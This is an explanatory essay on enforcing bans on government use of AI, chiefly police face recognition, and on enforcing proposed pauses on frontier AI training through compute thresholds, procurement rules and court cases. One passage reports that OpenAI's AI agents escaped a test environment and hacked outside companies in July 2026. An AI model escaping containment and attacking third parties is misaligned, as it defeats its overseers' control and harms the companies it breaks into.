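# Enforcing bans on government use of AI and enforcing pauses on frontier AI training

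## What each ban forbids and whom it binds

People use the word "ban" for two different ways of restraining artificial intelligence (AI). Some governments forbid their own agencies to buy or use certain AI systems; the best-known cases are the American cities that keep facial recognition from their police. Other proposals, none of them in force, would stop companies and foreign countries from training AI models more capable than today's. Enforcing either kind of ban means getting people to comply and dealing with those who don't, which is quite different work in a city police department than in an industry that spans several continents.

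San Francisco makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition on city-issued software or devices, or to use information that comes from it. A city detective who has a clear still of a burglar from a shop's camera therefore may not run software that compares the burglar's face with booking photographs and lists likely matches. The shopkeeper may run the same software on the same picture, because the law does not apply to companies or individuals, as Mehrotra (2019) reported at the time in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*.

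No company is yet barred from starting a training run. In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in the US Congress that would change that. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would halt work on any AI system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and its safety rules. A company with a finished data centre and a design for a new model would have to wait. Neither bill had become law by November 2026.

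### Face searches, training and chips

A facial recognition search starts from one picture, the probe image. Software reduces the face in it to a list of numbers, compares that list with the lists for photographs in a database, and ranks the stored faces by similarity. *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, part of the Portland, Oregon, city code, describes the same steps in its legal definition, as a "one-to-many search" that yields a few ranked candidates or a negative result. An officer must then decide whether any candidate is the right person. The search takes seconds, and neither the software nor the photographs need to be in the officer's building.

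Developers make an AI model by training it. A modern model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the text that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. The same computers can do either, so an inspector cannot tell from counting them whether anyone is using them for training.

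Those machines contain AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications side by side. The usual yardstick is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is an amount of computing power equal to one of them. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the number that a machine does each second. Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run, and for language models engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

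training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in the House bill. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At that rate, one chip would need almost 800 years, while ten thousand would need about a month and draw more than ten megawatts of electricity.

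### The names of the rules

A use ban forbids named bodies from using a kind of AI system, whoever owns it. A procurement ban forbids a public body from buying, licensing or accepting such a system. A police force can use a system without buying it by asking a neighbouring force to run a search, and a city that buys ordinary phones may acquire face recognition that nobody there intends to use. Cities therefore often write both bans into one law. Tempe, Arizona, did so in October 2026 for automated licence plate readers, which are cameras that log passing cars. ABC15's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban police use of automated license* reported that the council voted 6–1 to stop the city and its police from buying, using or accessing them, with some exceptions.

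A training pause is a temporary halt to training AI models beyond a stated limit. Most proposals target frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Many set the limit as an amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

The word "moratorium" causes the most confusion. It means a temporary prohibition of anything, and campaigners use it for both kinds of rule. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, describes a US bill that would ban federal procurement of biometric surveillance systems and make grants to the states conditional on matching bans. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on governments to "institute a moratorium", by which it means a halt to training at private laboratories.

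### The act and the actor

Much of the argument over AI bans conflates two questions. The first is whether a rule forbids a use of AI or the making of a model, and the second is whether it binds the government that issues it or somebody else. The answers are independent, so there are four kinds of rule.

| | Binds the government that makes the rule | Binds others |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbids a use** | San Francisco's ban on face recognition by its own police and other departments | Portland's ban on face recognition by private businesses in places open to the public |
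| **Forbids making a model** | A state that halts its own training project (hypothetical) | A pause on companies and foreign states (proposed) |

Portland fills both cells of the top row. In 2020 its council passed two ordinances on the same day, as the City of Portland announced. One barred city bureaus from acquiring or using face recognition, with immediate effect, and the other barred private entities from using it in places of public accommodation from January 2021. Because the mayor does not direct private entities, the council needed another way to enforce the second ban, so it gave injured people a right to sue. A successful claimant can recover actual damages or $1,000 for each day of violation, whichever is greater, and a court may add lawyers' fees.

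A city's ban also may not bind every public body that its residents deal with. Portland's ordinance on private entities does not apply to the federal government, the State of Oregon or any other city or county. The City and County of San Francisco (2019) defined its ban to exclude federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port, and to exempt the district attorney and the sheriff for investigations and prosecutions if they certify the need in writing.

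The lower left cell has no established example. The closest case is a company that stops its own work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. An organisation that halts its own project can give the order and check its own machines. Outsiders have less information, so a rival would need some way to verify that the machines had stopped.

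The usual argument against letting each developer or country pause itself is competition. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are*, that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. A city council that bans its own police from running face searches gets most of what it wants even if the next city allows them. A training pause loses much of its point if one capable developer continues, so its advocates need a rule from the lower right cell, which binds people who did not write it and may not want it.

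A pause on frontier AI training has to restrain both companies and foreign states. A government can fine a company on its territory, inspect its premises or prosecute its managers. It has no such authority over a foreign state, which must either agree to the pause or be pressured into complying.

San Francisco's rule for its police and a worldwide halt to training differ in both what they forbid and whom they bind. If the city's rule is easier to enforce, the reason may be what it forbids, or just that the council was binding its own employees. Portland's rule for shops helps separate these explanations because it differs from San Francisco's only in whom it binds.

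### Four tasks of enforcement

Enforcing any of these rules consists of four tasks: stating the rule clearly enough that someone can recognise a breach, detecting breaches, attributing them to whoever committed them, and responding.

San Francisco's definition of face recognition is broad, covering any "automated or semi-automated process" that helps to identify or verify someone by their face. The detective's search clearly falls under it, but so does unlocking a phone with one's face, and the city had to write exceptions for ordinary devices. A training pause is harder to define. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time, but gave no measure of power. A compute threshold supplies a number. Another approach is to start from claims that a machine could help to check. *AI Verification is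 needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives the example that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training. Amodo works on verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can test only one.

How easily a violation can be detected depends on who holds the evidence. A city owns its police department's records and can demand reports. San Francisco, for example, requires departments to include violations of their surveillance policies in the reports they publish. Evidence of a forbidden training run would be in a private or foreign data centre, whose owner has commercial and perhaps military reasons to keep inspectors out.

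Detecting a violation is a separate task from identifying who is responsible. Nolan writes that Hugging Face noticed and contained the July 2026 intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its internal testing. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI recognised that its own models were involved. The intrusion was a cyberattack, not a breach of a ban, but the same problem can arise when enforcing a ban on government use or a pause on training. An inspector might find a face search without knowing which agency asked for it, or a large training run on rented chips without knowing who the customer was.

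Penalties range from workplace discipline to prison. Tempe's ordinance allows the city to dismiss employees who violate it. Casar's bill would punish reckless breaches of certain provisions with fines and up to 20 years in prison, The Standard reports. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. It would not pause training, because it covers only systems that their operators offer to others and excludes models that a company is still training or keeps for itself.

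If detection, attribution or punishment is weak, the other two deter less. The penalty a rule-breaker should expect is roughly the chance of detection, times the chance that the authority can then identify the culprit, times the penalty itself. Suppose an authority detected one breach in ten and could attribute half of those. For a company that weighs expected penalties, a $20 million fine would then deter about as much as a guaranteed fine of $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

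### Origins and record

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved its ban on 14 May 2019, the first by any American city. The events behind it began some years earlier, when a licence plate reader mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle, Mehrotra reports, and a review of police surveillance followed.

The demand for a training pause reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to step in if the laboratories would not stop. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

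The third document, "Pacing the Frontier", was published by employees of the leading AI companies on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The blogger Zvi reprinted it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. How far "pacing" overlaps with a pause is unclear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds the term vague and proposes thresholds for especially risky kinds of automated research, beyond which companies would have incentives to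 move staff and chips to other work. AI might still improve much faster than it does today under that version, so it would be much looser than the halt proposed in the 2023 letter.

Use bans have been in force long enough for people to test them and get round them. After San Francisco's ban, its police had other agencies attempt at least five face matches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. The San Francisco Police Department also lists an addendum on facial recognition use to its 2022 surveillance report. By contrast, no government has enforced a training pause by law and no treaty provides for one, so evidence about enforcing a pause has to come from proposals, models, technical tests and governments' experience restricting AI chip exports. The signatories of 2026 wrote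 that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace across the frontier. New legislation may come, since voters with AI high among their concerns gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge its shape still unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

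## How a ban on buying or using a system binds a government

A city council that bans a technology relies on routine administrative procedures to enforce the ban. Departments need a budget to spend money and a purchasing office to sign most contracts, and the council can require them to report what they own. San Francisco attached its rules to those steps in chapter 19B of its Administrative Code. A department that wants surveillance equipment such as licence plate readers needs permission from the Board of Supervisors, the city's council. The chapter bans face recognition outright, and this permission cannot lift the ban.

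### From ordinance to contract

Suppose San Francisco's airport wants cameras that read number plates. It writes an impact report on how the cameras work, where they will go, what they cost and how they may affect civil liberties. It also drafts a policy that lists who may see the data, how long the airport will keep them, which other agencies may receive them and what sanctions staff face for misuse. A city technology committee considers the policy at a public hearing and recommends that the Board adopt, change or reject it. The airport must publish both documents at least 30 days before the Board's first public meeting on the policy. The Board then votes on the policy as an ordinance. San Francisco Council on Information Technology's *Airport* (2026) records that one such process ended on 25 February 2026, when the Board approved amended rules for the airport's plate readers and parking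 guidance system.

A department needs this approval before it applies for a grant, accepts a donation, borrows equipment or agrees to share someone else's. Otherwise, a department could win a federal grant first and then come to the Board with free equipment and a deadline for spending the money, and a refusal would look wasteful. The same procedure covers any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider regularly supplies a department with surveillance data.

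Vendors also have a reason to check whether a sale is allowed. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that a city's officials had no authority to make, so a company that sells forbidden software to a police department may not get paid. The ban can stop a sale without anyone inspecting a police station, because the purchasing officer can refuse to sign or the vendor's lawyer can advise against it.

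Equipment that departments already owned was harder to deal with. The chapter required departments to submit an inventory within 60 days, which the city then had to publish, and let them keep using the equipment until the Board approved a policy for it. Departments originally had 180 days to propose those policies. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) replaced that deadline with a twice-yearly public report on how much equipment still lacked a policy. A department that is slow to write a policy can therefore keep using its old equipment, with no consequence except being listed in the report.

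The 2024 amendments also shortened the surveillance report that each department must give the Board. Departments no longer have to list the outside bodies with which they shared data, or the yearly cost of each technology. They must now describe each policy violation, with its date and place, instead of giving only general information. After a department's first Annual Surveillance Report, later ones are due every two years. The stated aim of reducing administrative burdens is fair for a chapter this long, but the list of recipients would have helped anyone trying to find out whether the police had sent pictures elsewhere for a face search.

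Voters had already loosened the rules for the police in March 2024, when they passed Proposition E. The police may now acquire and use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy. They may continue after that unless the Board passes an ordinance against it, whereas other departments need the Board to vote in favour.

None of this permits face recognition. The prohibition applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, and its exceptions do not include the one-year allowance. The text is less clear about emergencies. When someone faces imminent death or serious injury, a department may use surveillance technology "without following the provisions" of the chapter for at most seven days, and must report to the Board within 60 days. A police lawyer could argue that this also lifts the face recognition ban. I find that argument weak, because the ban has its own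 list of exceptions and emergencies are not on it.

### What "obtain, retain, access, or use" covers

The chapter does not define the four verbs, but each prohibits a different act. "Obtain" covers a gift as well as a purchase. "Retain" covers keeping software that a department had before the ban. "Access" covers logging in to a system that somebody else owns and hosts, and "use" covers running a search or acting on its result.

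All four apply only to city-issued software and devices, so the ban, read literally, does not cover an officer who runs a face search on a private phone. But the second half of the ban, which covers information from face recognition, would apply when the officer brought the result back to a city computer.

That second half is grammatically ambiguous, because "on City-issued software" could describe where the face recognition runs or where the department handles the resulting information. On the first reading, the ban does not cover a name that a neighbouring police force found with its own software. Two other subsections support the second reading. One excuses departments that receive face recognition results by accident, which would be unnecessary if receiving results from outside were lawful. The other lets departments receive surveillance data from outsiders except where the face recognition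 ban restricts this freedom, which implies that the ban does restrict it.

The excuse for accidental receipt applies only if the department did not request or solicit the information and logs the event in its surveillance report. Suppose a sheriff's office in another county emails a San Francisco detective the name of a burglary suspect, which it found through a face search that nobody in the city requested. Opening the email is not a breach if the department logs it. Interviewing the suspect the next day is more doubtful, because the excuse covers "inadvertent or unintentional" use and the interview is deliberate. The department could reply that it met both conditions and that the city cannot reasonably expect a detective to forget a name.

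Boston's ordinance, which the city council passed unanimously in June 2020, settles that case in the detective's favour. Boston police investigating a specific crime may use evidence that another agency obtained through face recognition, as long as no city official generated or requested it. The ordinance also forbids officials to run face recognition through outside companies, and Universal Hub's *Boston City Council votes to ban facial-surveillance technology* reported that it would stop the city from buying data from companies that might use the technology. According to WBUR's *Boston Bans Use Of Facial Recognition Technology*, the ordinance does not bind private companies or federal agencies such as the FBI.

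In both cities, then, whether a result from outside is lawful depends largely on whether someone in the city asked for it. A request can be a phone call that leaves no record, so this part of the ban is much harder to enforce than the part about purchases. Agencies exploit this difference when one runs a search for another.

### Why a purchase rule is not enough

Boston banned the use of face recognition when the city was not using it. Its police considered the technology unreliable, but Universal Hub reported that a planned upgrade to their camera network would include a face recognition module. *Boston City Council votes to ban use of facial recognition technology* (Wray, 2020) also linked the ordinance to the upgrade of the city's video analysis software. A rule against buying face recognition might have had no effect, because the module would have come with the camera upgrade.

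San Francisco had the opposite problem, because its 2019 ban also covered phones with face unlock. The Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which passed 11–0 that December, lets departments buy such devices under certain conditions. The department must state in writing that it is not buying the device for its face recognition. The city's purchaser must determine in writing that the manufacturer builds the feature in, that the city needs the device's other functions and that no version without the feature is available. Departments that have these devices must certify their compliance every year and post the certificate online.

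The difference between a rule on purchases and a rule on use shows in a few cases:

| Case | A rule against paid purchases only | San Francisco's face recognition ban |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor offers a free trial, and an officer opens it on a city computer | No breach, because nobody pays | Breach: access and use |
| A charity donates a licence | No breach | Breach: obtain |
| A software update adds face search to a video system that the city owns, and nobody uses it | No breach | Lawful if the feature is built in, the city cannot delete it and needs the system's other functions |
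| An officer switches that feature on and runs a search | No breach | Breach: use |
| The city buys phones with face unlock | Breach, unless the rule has an exception | Lawful after written findings, if staff leave the feature off |

A procurement ban can be written to cover donated systems and trials, but it still doesn't apply when a vendor adds a banned capability through an update under an old contract. A use ban alone covers that case but is harder to enforce. If a police department may own face recognition as long as it never runs it, an auditor has to show that a search took place, and the evidence may be a log on the vendor's server. A purchase is easier to trace because it leaves an invoice, a budget line and usually a signature from outside the department. Cities gain a good deal from having both rules, because the purchase ban removes most opportunities for secret use before auditors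 have to look for it.

### A law or an order from the top

A police chief can forbid face recognition without an ordinance by issuing a directive, which officers must obey or face discipline. A directive can take effect the same afternoon, but the chief can withdraw it just as quickly or grant an exception that nobody outside the department hears about. It usually gives residents no right to go to court over a breach, and it does not bind the parks department or the next chief. An ordinance binds the chief too, and only the council can repeal it. The council must do so in public, but needs only another vote.

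The fastest recent ban on AI use came from President Trump. On 27 February 2026, he directed every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the products of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies responded. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise the model. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Claude, and managers at the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools.

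These agencies all answered to the man who gave the order, and their own technicians controlled the accounts. Removal was slower where Claude was part of larger systems, and the Pentagon gave its components 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily stopped the government from carrying out the order. An administration can impose a use ban on its own agencies within days, but the ban can still be challenged in court as unlawful.

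### When the ban covers private businesses

Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, has tried to ban a use by people who do not work for it, which is harder than restricting its own employees. The National Law Review reports that from 5 June 2026, no business in the county, including non-profits, may collect, store, use or sell customers' biometric information, which includes face images, voice recordings and fingerprints. A supermarket, for example, may not match shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves.

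Erie County can't control the supermarket's software through its own purchasing or budget, so enforcement starts with disclosure. Businesses that already hold biometric data must disclose it to the county's Division of Consumer Protection with a plan for deleting it, according to WRVO's *Poloncarz signs Erie County’s biometrics privacy law into effect* (2026). The county's *Biometrics Transparency and Privacy Act* gives them 30 days from that notice to certify by affidavit that they have deleted the data. Civil penalties range from $1,000 to $5,000 for each day a violation continues.

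According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Erie County Becomes First County in New York State to Ban Collection*, a law firm's summary, the higher figure is for failing to destroy old data, and violators have 30 days to comply before penalties begin. A supermarket that kept its database for 60 days beyond that period could owe $300,000. But one that waited for the county to find out and then deleted everything within 30 days might owe nothing. If the county applies the period that way, a business has little to lose by keeping quiet until it is caught.

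Portland relies on lawsuits by injured people, and Erie County relies on a public office. In both places, someone outside the business has to find out that it is using a system, probably from a complaint or a former employee. San Francisco can also miss violations, but it already has an inventory, a purchasing record and authority over the people involved. This difference alone makes the same technology harder to keep out of a shop than out of a police station, which supports the view that who a rule binds matters at least as much as what it forbids.

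### Buying rules that reach suppliers

A government can also restrain private companies without fining them, by contracting only with those that meet its conditions. One example is Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019, which covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. One part stops federal agencies from buying the equipment. Another, in force since August 2020, stops them from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if that use is unrelated to the federal contract.

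A firm that sells office chairs to the army and has Hikvision cameras at its warehouse must replace the cameras, obtain a waiver or stop selling to the army, even if the cameras never film soldiers. Congress has not made it illegal for the firm to own the cameras, and a competitor that sells only to the public can keep the same ones.

Enforcement relies mainly on contractors' own declarations. Under the rule that put this part into effect, a bidder had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own records and declare whether it used the equipment, but it did not have to commission an audit. A contractor that discovered the equipment during a contract had one business day to report it, and a knowingly false declaration could lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The declaration covered only the bidder, not its parent company or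 subsidiaries. Anyone who visits the warehouse can at least see cameras, but a visit would reveal much less about whether a company was meeting a condition on what it computes.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far officials can stretch buying rules without a statute as explicit as Section 889. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

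On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply its model. Anthropic refused. Alongside the president's order, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This went beyond Section 889 in one respect, because it would have barred military suppliers from selling to Anthropic as well as from using its products.

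Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the statute Hegseth relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers procurement for national security systems and gives him no power to make all defence contractors cut ties with a company. The court accepted, however, that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI vendor.

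The government's lawyers had defended a much narrower restriction than the one Hegseth announced. They told the court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon told them otherwise by some other means.

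The other case concerned a separate designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported in April. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, a ruling that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for the president and the Pentagon. The vote was 2–1, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that whether a company is a supply chain risk depends on what it does, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

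That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The ruling may not be final. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, notes that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and thinks the court will probably agree. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

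For now, a US agency has a strong legal basis for keeping a developer's model out of its own work, and some basis for keeping it out of the work contractors do for the agency. The government would need clearer authority from Congress, and a motive other than punishing criticism, to make everyone who sells to the military join a general boycott of the developer.

### Could purchases enforce a training pause?

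A government that wanted AI developers to stop training larger models might refuse to buy from any that continued. Whether this would work depends partly on how much the developers need its money. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at over $47 billion in May 2026. A run rate takes sales over a recent short period and scales them up to a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, so the comparison is:

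$100 million ÷ $47 billion ≈ 0.2%

At that run rate, Anthropic would take in $100 million in about 19 hours. If the company had to choose between this contract and its next model, the contract alone would hardly affect the decision.

The ratio is rough. The $200 million is a ceiling, so actual payments may be lower. The agreement dates from 2025, when Anthropic's sales were far smaller, and a run rate can fall. More importantly, the ratio leaves out other agencies and all the private companies that use Claude in work for the government. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that over one hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. A company suing over its losses has an incentive to overestimate them. Still, a loss of $3 billion would be about 6% of the run rate and 30 times the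 yearly value of the contract.

Most of the government's leverage therefore comes through its suppliers, which suggests a law like Section 889. Congress could forbid agencies to contract with any company that trains a model above a compute threshold, or that uses models from a company that does. Large contractors would then have to choose between their federal work and their AI supplier. If Congress extended the condition to cloud companies that rent chips to developers, those that also sell to the government would have to choose between the two groups of customers.

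Such a law would have the same weaknesses as Section 889. Unless Congress closed the gap, a developer could train its models in a subsidiary and sell to the government through the parent. Contractors would have to declare facts about other companies' data centres that they could not check. The law would not deter a foreign laboratory that sells nothing to the US government or its suppliers, or a domestic company willing to give up those sales for a lead in AI.

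The government would also have to be willing to carry out its threat not to buy. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting at which he threatened to exclude the company. In April, weeks after Hegseth's designation of the company, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model. An agency that badly wants the best model can't easily threaten to refuse it, and under a pause the models it had to refuse would be the most capable ones. The threat did not work on Anthropic in February, but it concerned limits that the company regarded as essential to its purpose. A company that cared less about those limits, or that made a larger share of its sales to the federal government, might have given way.

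## When a banned agency gets results from someone else

A police force banned from running face recognition can still get a name from it. Another agency can run the search at the force's request, which is called a borrowed search, or a private party, such as a shop with its own system, can hand over a result. The force can also buy a different tool that does nearly the same job without comparing faces.

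Whether any of this breaks a ban depends on what "use" means. It could mean operating the software, asking someone else to operate it, or relying on the result. A detective who emails a photograph to a neighbouring force and then arrests the man it identifies has not operated the software, but has asked another force to do so and relied on the result.

### Borrowed searches

San Francisco's detectives got outside searches mainly from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre where federal, state and local police pool information. In a letter to the Board of Supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) described four requests by two unnamed officers. On 20 May 2020, one officer sent the centre stills of a robbery suspect. Eight days later, the same officer sent pictures from another robbery and from an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021, the other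 officer sent footage and photographs from a stabbing investigation to the centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer eventually recognised the stabbing suspect, after the investigator had sent three alerts to colleagues and other agencies.

The department's four requests probably correspond to the five searches in the Washington Post investigation by MacMillan (2024), because one request covered two crimes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* gives the number as six.

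The first officer may not have known the rule. The ban took effect on 15 July 2019, but the department did not hold training on it until September 2020, four months after that officer's requests. The second officer has less of an excuse. In January 2021, five months before the requests about the stabbing, all members of the department received notice in a bulletin that they could not lawfully use face recognition results from "city or non-city entities" outside very narrow exceptions.

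Nobody in the city operated the software, but the department's spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. So the police interpreted the ban's ambiguous wording as covering results from another agency's software.

Austin's city council tried from the start to stop city employees from getting face recognition results from others. Its June 2020 resolution bars them from using the technology or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. Austin's officers then discovered that the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, had a contract with Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures taken from social media and other websites.

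MacMillan found that between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask explicitly for a face search. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results, but the documents contain no clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name around. In December 2022, a detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him.

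Some of the searches seem to have led to suspects. One Austin officer replied to a set of photographs with "That's him! Thank you very much," and the man in them now faces a charge of aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a suspect in the armed robbery of a shop. He says he is innocent. Prosecutors say that he has the same hand tattoo as the robber and that a social media video shows him in the same clothes. Police generally describe a face match as a lead that other evidence must confirm, so a defendant may never learn that his case began with a face search.

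Clearview forbids police customers to share their access with anyone outside their agency. In 2023 its chief executive told them that the company would also restrict the export of results. Although a vendor can cancel an officer's login, it has little control over pictures the officer can copy. The Leander officer seems to have copied pictures into emails, and continued to do so after the 2023 announcement.

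Austin's wording makes its cases easier to judge than San Francisco's. An officer who relied on a result from Leander broke the resolution, whether or not anyone in Austin had asked for the search. The exception for imminent danger does not excuse the officer, because a department spokeswoman said that neither the department nor city officials had ever authorised these searches.

Milwaukee's police were not under a face recognition ban until 2026. They had no face recognition software of their own and sent pictures to outside agencies that did. According to Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the department first disclosed this in April 2025, but its chief of staff said the practice began before she took the job in late 2022. Records go back only to 2024, and managers gave officers their instructions orally. The police chief said the department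 had used the searches only for violent crime. An inspector added that, to his knowledge, no officer had treated a match alone as enough for an arrest.

Morales and Gutierrez report in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* that in November 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) learned that Milwaukee's police had used neighbouring forces' face recognition in 18 investigations. On 5 February 2026 a member of the Fire and Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, asked whether the police were still doing this. The inspector answered that the department was using face recognition "as needed". Another commissioner said she had not known and that her trust was diminished.

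The next day the department announced a moratorium on "any and all" use and said the chief would issue a directive banning face recognition for all members. The department used the technology only by borrowing, so if "use" meant operating the software, the directive would have stopped nothing. The inspector had also called borrowing "using". The moratorium is to last until the department has a formal policy, and when Morales and Gutierrez asked some weeks later, the department reported no change.

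The department did this without buying anything. It next planned to accept an offer from a company called Biometrica, which would provide free face recognition software in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs.

Milwaukee's city council also had trouble intervening. A 2023 state law lets it change the department's written procedures by a two-thirds vote, but while the practice rested on oral instructions, the council had nothing to amend. The commission could still issue a directive to the chief, and several members were openly discussing one when he acted first.

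### What the small numbers show

Five searches in San Francisco, 13 in Austin and 18 investigations in Milwaukee are small numbers for large cities, but all three are minimums. San Francisco's figure comes from the police department's own report, Austin's from emails that reporters obtained, and Milwaukee's from a department that kept no records before 2024. All three counts would probably miss a request that an officer made by phoning a friend in another force. Secure Justice, an advocacy group that is suing San Francisco's police, says the practice there is more widespread than the department admits.

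The figures come from such different records that we can't use them to rank the cities. Austin's police may have gotten results from others more often than San Francisco's police did, or reporters may just have obtained more of the Austin department's emails.

The numbers also say little about how well borrowed searches work. San Francisco's five produced no match, but suppose that each had a 45% chance of success. The chance of five failures in a row would then be:

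(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

A tool that succeeds almost half the time would fail five times in a row about one time in 20. The five failures are therefore just about compatible with such a tool, and also with one that never succeeds. They are even weaker evidence than this suggests, because two of the five searches were for the same stabbing suspect and so were not independent.

Judging whether the bans reduced face searches would require a count of searches from before the bans began. A police force that now has other agencies run a handful of searches a year has mostly complied if it used to run hundreds, but has hardly changed if it never ran more than a handful.

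The records show that Austin's officers needed only one willing colleague in a suburb and his email address to have a search run for them. The robbery unit was passing his name to other detectives, so at least part of the force treated the practice as routine.

### Leads that nobody requested

In 2020 San Francisco's police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked for help identifying him. The regional intelligence centre ran the picture through face recognition software and sent back a name. The police charged a suspect. They said they had not asked for a face search and that several officers had already recognised the man.

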